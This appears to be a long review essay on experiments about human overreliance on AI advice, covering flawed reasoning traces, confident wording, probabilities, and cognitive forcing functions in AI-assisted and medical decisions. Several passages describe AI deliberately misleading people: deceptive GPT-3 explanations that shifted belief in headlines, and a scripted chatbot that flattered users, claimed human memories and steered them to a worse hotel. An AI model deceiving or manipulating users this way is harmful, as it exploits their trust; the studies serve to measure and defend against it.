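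In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants a picture, a description of an everyday situation, and a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. In some cases, the researchers had deliberately made the reasoning skip a necessary step, contradict itself or include an invented detail. Participants judged whether the reasoning contained an error. An earlier version of the paper separates verdicts that matched the majority's moral judgment from those that didn't.

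| Flaw in the reasoning | Reported an error, verdict matched majority | Reported an error, verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

The first row shows how strongly the verdict affects what people think of the reasoning. Over a quarter of participants reported an error in sound reasoning when it led to an unpopular verdict. Participants also noticed real flaws more often when the verdict was unpopular. This helps people who already have an opinion about the answer, but it would be less useful on questions like Theta's, where people either had no opinion or leaned towards the wrong answer.

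Readers overlooked missing steps more often than other flaws. In the revised paper, 27.5% of participants who saw reasoning with a missing step both overlooked it and reported high trust or agreement, about twice the rate for contradictions or invented details. Park and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge reasoning that six models, including GPT-5.2 itself, produced on their own, and it identified missing steps as the most common flaw. They acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating, in which case readers were right not to object.

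A related flaw is an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated how true 20 news headlines were on a five-point scale. An AI then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. Some participants saw only the label, while others also saw a supporting reason written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

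Adding an explanation to a wrong label made the label more persuasive. Belief in false headlines rose by 0.32 points more than with the wrong label alone, and belief in true headlines fell by 0.72 points more. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though Danry and colleagues had not preregistered that comparison. This may be partly because honest explanations often matched what people already believed, which left less room for change.

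Danry and colleagues called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. Suppose an AI says that a report of a new city tax is false because the mayor dislikes taxes. This explanation is invalid because the report could be true even if the mayor does dislike taxes. On false headlines, people's belief ratings were 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (*p* = 0.02), enough to cancel the extra persuasion. On true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People who scored higher on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected.

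A careful reader can find a contradiction or an invalid argument using only the text. But the reader can't tell whether a valid argument rests on a false premise without knowing the facts or looking them up. This may be why links helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment when explanations alone did not.

### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by having GPT-4 add words such as "definitely" or "might" without changing the content. Participants noticed 50.4% of flaws in hedged reasoning, 47.0% in neutral reasoning and 40.5% in confident reasoning. The drop with confident wording was statistically significant.

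Confident wording doesn't seem to work by making people trust the model more. Average trust was 2.70 out of 7 with both neutral and confident wording, and agreement with the verdict hardly changed. Confident wording may instead make people less likely to object to any reasoning, even when it has no flaw. The published averages for tone cover only flawed reasoning, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

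Participants who reported the flaw in the reasoning trusted the model less, giving an average rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it. Those who missed it trusted the model about as much as people who read flawless reasoning, whose average rating was 3.23.

### Traces, summaries and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues tested reasoning traces on people who could follow the subject but probably not solve the problems. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, divided them into five groups of 25, and gave each person eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

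| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People who saw a full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and about the same share of wrong ones. By this measure, traces helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments on both sides did. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no reasoning. These results don't support the paper's abstract, which describes traces and arguments for the answer as "persuasive but not informative" and reports that only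 arguments on both sides helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Showing people arguments for the answer raised their acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, which fits the paper's warning a little better. Showing them arguments on both sides lowered it by 7.3 points, which is roughly one standard error. But each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgments, and the main text reports no significance tests. The experiment is too small to show either that traces mislead people or that two-sided arguments protect them.

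When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which summarising could remove. Consistent with this, people who found a summary unhelpful were less accurate (58.3%) than people who found a full trace unhelpful, but the samples are small, so this evidence is only suggestive.

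### The layout of the reasoning

Lim and colleagues tested whether organising reasoning more clearly would help people check it. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning traces from OpenAI's GPT-5 in six formats. They put a single mistake into some of the traces to test whether people could find it. For each format, the table gives the share of people who preferred it, the share who reported an error in a correct trace, and the share who identified the step with the mistake.

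| Format | Preferred | False alarms | Found the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People liked the format with a plan best, but found many more mistakes in plain step-by-step reasoning. A plan might distract readers from the individual steps, or make the solution look sound because it follows the plan. People also did well when the reasoning broke the problem into smaller ones, finding 90.5% of the mistakes. That format had the highest rate of false alarms, even though participants most often named it as best for locating errors and for critical evaluation.

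These rates come from very few decisions. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so the lowest and highest false-alarm rates differ by about three people's answers. The comparison was also uneven because Lim and colleagues put mistakes into all six formats for arithmetic and logic problems but into only two for factual questions. Participants might also have spotted a mistake by remembering a correct version, since they saw the same problem in all six formats, while a chatbot user normally sees only one.

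### Probabilities instead of prose

A model can also show an estimated probability for each answer. Marusich and colleagues, citing Steyvers and colleagues, note that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answer. Showing probabilities could correct this. A probability is quick to read and contains no argument that could persuade the reader. But it is useful only if it is lower when the model's answer is wrong.

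Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared probabilities with explanations on visual puzzles in which people choose the missing picture from eight options. In their first study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, with a chance to change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, while confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 without improving accuracy, which was 48.8%.

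The second study put 100 students into five groups of 20. One group worked alone, and the others saw an AI's answers to ten puzzles, six of them right and four wrong. Cohen and colleagues measured error recovery, or how often people rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. Error recovery was 16.2% for people who saw written explanations and 37.5% for people who saw probabilities.

The first version of the paper used the phrase "Persuasion Paradox", which the August 2026 revision dropped. The revision kept both recovery rates but reported that recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups with AI help (*p* = 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). This does not show that the formats work equally well, because with 20 people in each group and four wrong answers each, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

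The choice of puzzles is a more serious problem than the *p*-value. The written explanations and their answers came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a smaller program built for this kind of puzzle. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each program would give six right answers and four wrong ones. People who saw explanations therefore faced different mistakes from people who saw probabilities, and possibly easier or harder puzzles. Even a very small *p*-value could not have shown that the explanations caused the lower recovery rate. A fair test would give both groups the same puzzles and the same wrong answers.

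Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups, ranging from 53.5% to 60.5%. The probabilities might have helped more if people had followed a fixed rule. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if participants had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its first choice was more than 10 percentage points ahead of its second, and otherwise kept their own. A similar rule was possible for the beer reviews.

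The third study reversed the ranking. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

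People who read the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. The evidence that they also recovered from more errors is less certain, because the paper reports exactly the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

The probabilities did badly here partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues had also asked the model to state its confidence in each option, so it generated these numbers as text. DCNet's probabilities came from its internal scores, and it often spread them over several options.

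The reason the written explanations did so well is less clear. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. The prompt may also have mattered, because it asked the model for a sentence or two about each of the four options, which would let readers compare them in a way that an argument for a single answer does not. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, in which adding reasons had not improved accuracy. The model's explanations clearly did better than these, but people who saw them still failed to correct more than half of the model's wrong answers.

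## The 2021 meal experiment on thinking before accepting advice

A designer can leave an explanation as it is and change what people have to do before they accept the advice. This is the idea behind cognitive forcing, which comes from emergency medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry attributed most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking. He argued that physicians could prevent many of them by reflecting on how they think and developing "cognitive forcing strategies", which are rules for stopping a familiar mistake before it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

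Ten years later, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013), in *Cognitive debiasing 2*, collected methods for reducing bias in diagnosis. They included:

- checklists
- a planned time-out in the operating room
- ruling out the worst case before settling on a diagnosis
- looking for evidence that supports the opposite of one's first impression

The evidence for these methods varies. In one study, deaths and complications fell after several hospitals adopted a surgical checklist, and psychologists have reduced bias in laboratory tasks by asking people to consider the opposite. Croskerry and colleagues listed no published examples for ruling out the worst case.

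Forcing functions vary in strength. A hospital that removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards makes one kind of fatal mistake impossible. An "if this, then that" rule leaves the mistake possible but requires a particular step, and weaker measures only encourage it.

Teaching people about bias works less directly than a checklist on an operating room wall, which doesn't depend on anyone suspecting a bias. A physician who has taken a course on bias still has to notice that a particular judgment may be biased, want to correct it, and know in which direction and by how much. Croskerry and colleagues point out that many physicians don't believe they are vulnerable to bias, and that those who suspect it in a particular case may still be unable to give up their first conviction.

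Croskerry's original strategies fall somewhere between the two, because physicians have to learn them and remember to use them. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) found in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* that medical students taught such strategies made no fewer diagnostic errors than other students. Unlike a course, software can enforce a step by withholding the next screen until the user completes it.

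According to Croskerry and colleagues, some emergency physicians already do something similar by waiting to read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, so that the notes can't influence their first impression.

### The task and the simulated AI

Buçinca and colleagues built three forcing functions into a program that gave advice about food. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to make it lower in carbohydrates without changing its flavour too much. They chose an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from a separate list of about ten. Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest. Someone guessing at random would pick that ingredient about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

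The AI was simulated, which let the researchers decide when it would be wrong. It listed the ingredients it had recognised in the photograph, picked the one highest in carbohydrates, and suggested four replacements. For each replacement, it showed an estimate of how much it would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

The researchers calculated flavour similarity from a database of flavour molecules. If *A* and *B* are the sets of molecules in two ingredients, their similarity is

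*F = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|*

or the number of molecules they share divided by the number found in at least one of them. The program then ranked replacements by the harmonic mean of the flavour similarity *F* and the carbohydrate reduction *C*, which is *2CF/(C + F)*. This average favours a balance between the two. A replacement that removes 90% of the carbohydrates but has a similarity of 0.4 scores 0.55, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.60.

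The AI's mistakes all came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. On a plate of steak, broccoli and potatoes, it might list only the steak and broccoli and suggest replacing one of them. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see what was missing. This explanation made the mistake fairly easy to find, unlike most explanations in earlier experiments.

The program came in six versions. The table gives the effect that Buçinca and colleagues expected each forcing function to have on people's thinking.

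| Version | What participants saw | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The photograph and the two lists | – |
| Explanation | Advice and explanation at once | – |
| Uncertainty | The same, plus the AI's confidence when it was unsure | – |
| On demand | Advice and explanation after clicking a button | People read an explanation they have asked for |
| Update | Advice and explanation after answering alone, with a chance to change the answer | People want to know why the AI disagrees with them |
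| Wait | Advice and explanation after a 30-second message that the AI was processing the image | People form a hypothesis while waiting, then check it against the explanation |

Earlier research also gave the forcing functions some support. In one study, people made better decisions when they decided alone before seeing an AI's recommendation, which suggests that seeing it first had anchored them. In another, delaying an algorithm's answer helped people assess its accuracy. The argument for showing advice only on request was that unsolicited advice can provoke resistance when it contradicts what someone already thinks. This is an odd reason to expect that showing advice on request would reduce overreliance, because people who resist advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong.

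The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They excluded 49 who had chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate in more than 55% of questions, and 12 who had seen only experimental designs that the paper does not report. Each of the remaining 199 had used two versions of the program, answering 13 questions with each. The first question with each version was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12.

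### What forcing gained and what it cost

Buçinca and colleagues mainly compared three groups of results: no AI, the two versions that showed an explanation immediately ("plain explanations" below), and the three forcing functions. The next table shows how people did on the first choice, finding the main source of carbohydrates. The last row is approximated from the published averages.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
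|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the main source | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| All questions: found the main source | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right: found the main source (derived) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

On questions where the AI gave wrong advice, nearly half of the people without AI found the main source, while people who saw the advice with a plain explanation did slightly worse than random guessing. Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48% (*p* = 0.003), and people who stopped following the AI seem to have mostly found the right ingredient instead of making some other mistake. Forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost to wrong advice, so people still did far worse than those without AI.

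Over all 12 questions, forcing made almost no difference, so it must have cost something on the nine where the AI was right. The paper doesn't report accuracy on those nine separately, but it follows from the other figures. If *a* is the share correct on all questions and *w* the share correct when the AI was wrong, then the share correct when the AI was right is

*r = (a − 0.25w) / 0.75*

With plain explanations this gives (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08)/0.75 = 0.72, and with forcing (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27)/0.75 = 0.67, which is about five points lower. This difference is approximate because the published averages are rounded and adjusted for differences between participants. Judging from their standard errors, it is uncertain by three or four points, so it could be due to chance.

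Taken at face value, a gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong slightly outweighs a loss of 5 points on the other three quarters. But if people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time (0.19/0.24). At 90%, the drop would be 2.6 points. Forcing could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did more harm than ignoring right advice.

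The derived figures suggest that forcing made people reject the AI's advice more often when it was wrong, not just more often overall. Suppose forcing had instead made people answer some questions as if they had no AI, regardless of whether the advice was right. To raise accuracy on wrong advice from 8% to 27%, they would have had to do this on about 46% of questions. Accuracy when the AI was right would then have fallen from 72% to about 57%, but it fell only to 67%.

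Many mistakes had nothing to do with overreliance. With forcing, someone answering 12 questions would miss the main source on about 5.2 of them, including about 3 where the AI had correctly named it. Someone who always copied the AI would have missed only three. Forcing people to think does little to prevent mistakes that come from ignoring good advice, and here it may have added a few.

### The full two-part choice

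Buçinca and colleagues counted an answer as fully correct only if people removed the right ingredient and also chose the best replacement.

| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: both choices correct | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| AI wrong: both choices correct | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI on both | – | 30% | 26% |

On this stricter measure, people given cognitive forcing still got more questions right when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.003), but the fall in overreliance was not significant. Overall performance did not improve, which contradicted one of the researchers' hypotheses. People with either kind of AI help did about twice as well as people without it, but far worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time.

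The stricter measure provides little evidence about the effect of forcing. When the AI was wrong, about a third of the people who found the right ingredient to replace also chose the best replacement, and that share was similar with forcing, with plain explanations and with no AI. Forcing apparently helped people find the ingredient but didn't help them choose its replacement.

Only the replacement ranked first by flavour and carbohydrates counted as the best. Even when the AI had recognised the right ingredient, a participant who considered its four suggestions and sensibly preferred the second would have been marked wrong. The measure therefore penalised some of the independent thinking that forcing was meant to encourage. Two other measures gave credit for near misses and showed the same pattern. When the AI was wrong, people cut carbohydrates by an average of 3% with plain explanations,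 11% with forcing and 24% without AI. Over all questions, the cut was about 35% with forcing and 36% with plain explanations.

### Effectiveness and acceptability

People may turn off or avoid a tool that makes them work harder. Buçinca and colleagues therefore predicted a trade-off, in which the designs people liked least would help them most when the advice was wrong. After each block, participants rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale.

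| Statement | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust this AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use this system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| I found this task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| The system was complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

People rated the forcing designs lower than plain explanations on trust and preference, but neither difference was significant. The only significant difference was that people found the forcing designs more complex. They did not find the task any harder, which is surprising if forcing worked by making them think more.

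The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that participants who trusted the AI more, or wanted to use it more often, did worse when it was wrong. The paper's abstract describes this as people giving the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But the individual forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another in ratings or performance. The correlations could arise even if everyone had used the same design, because people who trust an AI are more likely to follow its mistakes.

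A trade-off between satisfying users and helping them catch errors is still plausible. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, but did better on tests after lessons that demanded more effort. If users feel the same way about software, a company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction will tend to choose ones that lead people to miss more errors. The plate experiment also suggests this trade-off, since people trusted the version of the AI that led them to miss more errors.

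A newer experiment suggests that a forcing function can be effective without being a burden. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

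People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors and did not report a heavier mental load. People who considered a different step missed the most, yet participants rated that exercise more helpful. The difference in missed errors between these two groups was significant (*p* = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so there is no clear evidence that either forcing function was better than none. The experiment also shows that people can be wrong about which exercise helps them more, even when effort doesn't explain their preference.

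To limit the burden, Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing functions only on the small share of decisions where the software predicts a substantial benefit. By the arithmetic above, this could also avoid most of the harm that forcing functions do when the AI is right. But the software must be able to predict which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

### Need for cognition

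A forcing function can make people stop to think without making them enjoy it. In 1982 the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty proposed that people differ in their need for cognition, their tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. People high in the trait seek out information and examine it critically, while people low in it are more likely to use rules of thumb such as asking what the experts say, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Need for Cognition*. Wabash College's *The Need for Cognition Scale* describes a questionnaire that measures the trait with 34 items, later shortened to 18. Buçinca and colleagues used four of the items and divided participants at the median score.

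The researchers were concerned that cognitive forcing might mainly help people who already did well. People high in need for cognition found the main source of carbohydrates on 67% of all questions answered with AI help, compared with 44% for people low in it. The table shows the two groups' results separately, and the row for right advice is again a derived approximation.

| | High, plain explanations | High, forcing | Low, plain explanations | Low, forcing |
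|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the main source | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| AI wrong: made a different mistake | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| AI right: found the main source (derived) | 85% | 81% | 57% | 50% |
| AI wrong: both choices correct | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing helped people high in need for cognition more than others. This rests mainly on the last row, where that group improved by nine points (*p* = 0.002) and the other group by three, which was not significant. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other don't show that the groups differ. Based on the published standard errors, the six-point gap between them is uncertain by about four points. Both groups improved significantly at finding the main source, and by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points. The experiment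 gives some reason to worry about unequal benefits, but not much evidence of them.

The second row shows that, with plain explanations, people who enjoy thinking (those high in need for cognition) followed wrong advice far more often than people who don't. If overreliance came only from avoiding effort, the reverse should be true. People low in need for cognition made more mistakes of their own and missed the main source more often when the AI had named it. They seem to have paid less attention to the AI, whether it was right or wrong. A low rate of overreliance can therefore reflect carelessness as well as careful checking, which is another reason to measure how people respond to right advice too.

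The two groups also rated forcing differently. Among people high in need for cognition, who enjoy mental effort, trust fell from 3.89 with plain explanations to 3.56 with forcing, and willingness to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Both differences were significant. People low in the trait, who dislike mental effort, gave forcing the same trust rating as plain explanations (3.93) and a slightly higher preference rating.

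People high in need for cognition may have trusted the AI less because they noticed more of its mistakes, which would be a sensible response to an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time. But forcing increased the number of mistakes the other group caught by nearly as much, and that group trusted the AI as much as before. Another possibility is that people who would have thought about the meal anyway resented the delay. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people low in need for cognition might accept and benefit from stricter forcing.

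Members of the same group followed this up with software that adapts to the user. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. The software could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on demand. It learned from 142 people's decisions which kind of help to give in each situation, taking into account the person's need for cognition and what they seemed to know already.

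In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to maximise accuracy improved decisions for people both high and low in need for cognition. These results show what adapting the help could achieve under favourable conditions, because the software knew whether the AI's recommendation was right when choosing what to show, and could withhold wrong ones. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a real system would have only an estimate of its own accuracy.

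People low in need for cognition also rarely asked for help when it was available on demand. The on-demand design in the meal experiment may therefore have reduced overreliance partly because some people never saw the advice, which would also have kept them from benefiting when it was right.

Need for cognition doesn't always affect how well an intervention works. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people higher in the trait delegated fewer answers to a language model and did better when working without it. But the study found no evidence that the trait changed the effect of metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to reflect on their own thinking. An intervention can help people both high and low in the trait without narrowing the gap between them.

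### The limits of the experiment

Swapping ingredients in a photograph has no consequences for anyone's health, and participants had little reason to try hard. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work regardless of performance, and only the best performer in each of three batches received a $3 bonus. Buçinca and colleagues expect the results to apply more widely because experts making critical decisions also use rules of thumb. That is a good reason to expect overreliance among experts, but forcing may not help them as much, since a dietitian would probably notice missing potatoes without a 30-second wait.

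The AI also made only one kind of mistake, and the photograph contained what people needed to catch it. People without AI were right 49% of the time, so someone who thought for longer about the meal had a fair chance of finding the right answer. Forcing people to think about a question they can't answer would be less likely to help.

The experiment was too small to tell which forcing function worked best. The analysis of wrong advice covered 663 decisions, three from each of 221 blocks, or about 44 blocks for each of the five versions with AI. The forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, but with so few people using each, even a fairly large difference could have gone undetected. A designer therefore can't assume that any one of them would produce the average result for all three. They also slow people down by very different amounts, since a button adds almost no time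 but thirty seconds per decision is a serious delay for someone who makes hundreds of decisions a day.

Every version that showed the AI's advice, with or without a forcing function, also came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether plain explanations increased overreliance. It also can't show whether forcing made people read the explanations, because Buçinca and colleagues measured what people chose and how they rated the system, not what they read. Someone in the update version might have chosen to replace the potatoes on their own, seen the AI suggest replacing the broccoli, and kept their answer without looking at the list of ingredients.

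Testing this would take four versions of the program, one for each combination of forcing or no forcing and explanations or no explanations. If forcing reduced overreliance just as much when the AI gave only its answer, the benefit would come from people having an answer of their own, and the explanation would be unnecessary.

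## Experiments in which cognitive forcing failed

In medicine, where cognitive forcing began, trials without AI have had mixed results. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a checklist called SLOW, whose letters prompt doctors to ask whether they are sure, what might be lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be.

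Doctors and medical students worked through ten short cases online, each written to provoke a particular bias, such as overconfidence. Half of them had to complete a checklist after each case before they could move on. The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 cases, compared with 3.1 for the other half. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer correct cases with the checklist to 0.45 more.

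O'Sullivan and Schofield also asked 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital to think aloud while solving the cases, and gave SLOW to 15 of them. These participants said it helped them slow down and avoid bias. The researchers agreed, and judged that some treatment plans became safer even when the diagnosis did not improve. In the online trial, however, SLOW added only about 11 seconds per case, which was not a significant difference. The participants who praised SLOW were talking to a researcher whom some of them had known for years, while those online could click through the prompts unobserved.

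Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, tested a more demanding exercise on 186 students, who diagnosed four fictional patients. One group wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. The other two groups did the same, then noted the evidence for and against it, listed alternatives with the evidence for each (two in one group, six in the other), and chose a final diagnosis.

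| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impression only | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Asked for two alternatives | 49% | 42% | 70% |
| Asked for six alternatives | 45% | 41% | 72% |

Students who reflected listed the right diagnosis more often, partly because their longer lists had more chances to include it. But they kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. Of the 70 diagnoses they changed, 30 went from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that reconsidering made their diagnoses more accurate.

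Reviews of the medical research are more favourable. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making* covered 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals and found that guided reflection improved decisions, with an effect size of 0.38 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.52). Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies and estimated that such tools can produce small improvements. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results. In one trial, mental health professionals who had learned about bias made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, but similar training did not help the students studied by Sherbino and colleagues.

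Lambe and colleagues suggest that reflection may help experienced doctors more than students, who probably reason step by step already. Some earlier studies found that reflection helped only in complex cases, and none of the four patients in this study had a second condition to find.

### Biased advice about psychiatric patients

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues did reduce overreliance with forcing functions in the meal experiment, but they also reported that people high in need for cognition benefited more.

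Bias may be harder to catch than an error that is visible in a single case. If an AI recommends calling the police more often for patients from one ethnic group, each recommendation can look reasonable for that patient. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many patients, so thinking longer about one patient may not reveal it.

Changing the wording of the advice worked better in an earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged a feature of the case, without recommending an action, their decisions stayed unbiased.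 Neither experiment compared flags with forcing directly, but together they suggest that it can be easier to word biased advice so that it doesn't push people toward an action than to get people to resist it.

### Warnings with and without a required reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested cognitive forcing against a chatbot that tried to steer people. They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media with the chatbot's help. Its script called for 28 messages, ten of them manipulative. In some, the chatbot flattered the user or claimed to have human memories. In another, it praised one hotel warmly and described a cheaper, higher-rated hotel nearby in a single plain sentence.

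In two groups, a separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, the dog barked, named the suspected technique and asked a question about the message. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to write a reply before continuing. Two more groups had no dog but read a briefing on manipulation before the conversation, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people. In the table, compliance means that a participant chose what the chatbot favoured after receiving a manipulative message.

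| Group | Compliance | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

The warning that people could dismiss was the only measure that significantly reduced compliance (*p* = 0.004). Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. The researchers had predicted that the warning with a required reply would work best, but it did not differ significantly from no help (*p* = 0.147) or from the warning that people could dismiss (*p* = 0.194).

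Compliance is a looser measure than overreliance. The hotel choice had a better and a worse answer, which people could check by following links to the listings. But the chatbot might make a good suggestion after flattering someone, and accepting it would still count as compliance. The researchers also counted unanswered questions as refusals, which affected 54 of the 300 final decisions in the two tasks. An 18-point drop in compliance therefore shows that the warning made people less willing to follow the chatbot, but not that all their decisions improved.

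### Writing answers with a fallible model

When people edit an AI's text instead of accepting or rejecting it, they can also keep part of its wrong advice. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 employees of their own company write answers to questions about topics like leave and travel. Each question came with a policy document and an answer suggested by a language model. Four of the eight suggested answers were wrong but sounded plausible.

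On half of the tasks, participants used one of three forcing functions. One group wrote their own answer before seeing the model's, another read the document first, and a third saw highlights on the parts of the document that most resembled the model's answer. Highlighting hardly counts as forcing, since it doesn't require people to do anything. One participant also complained that the highlights nearly always missed the passage with the answer.

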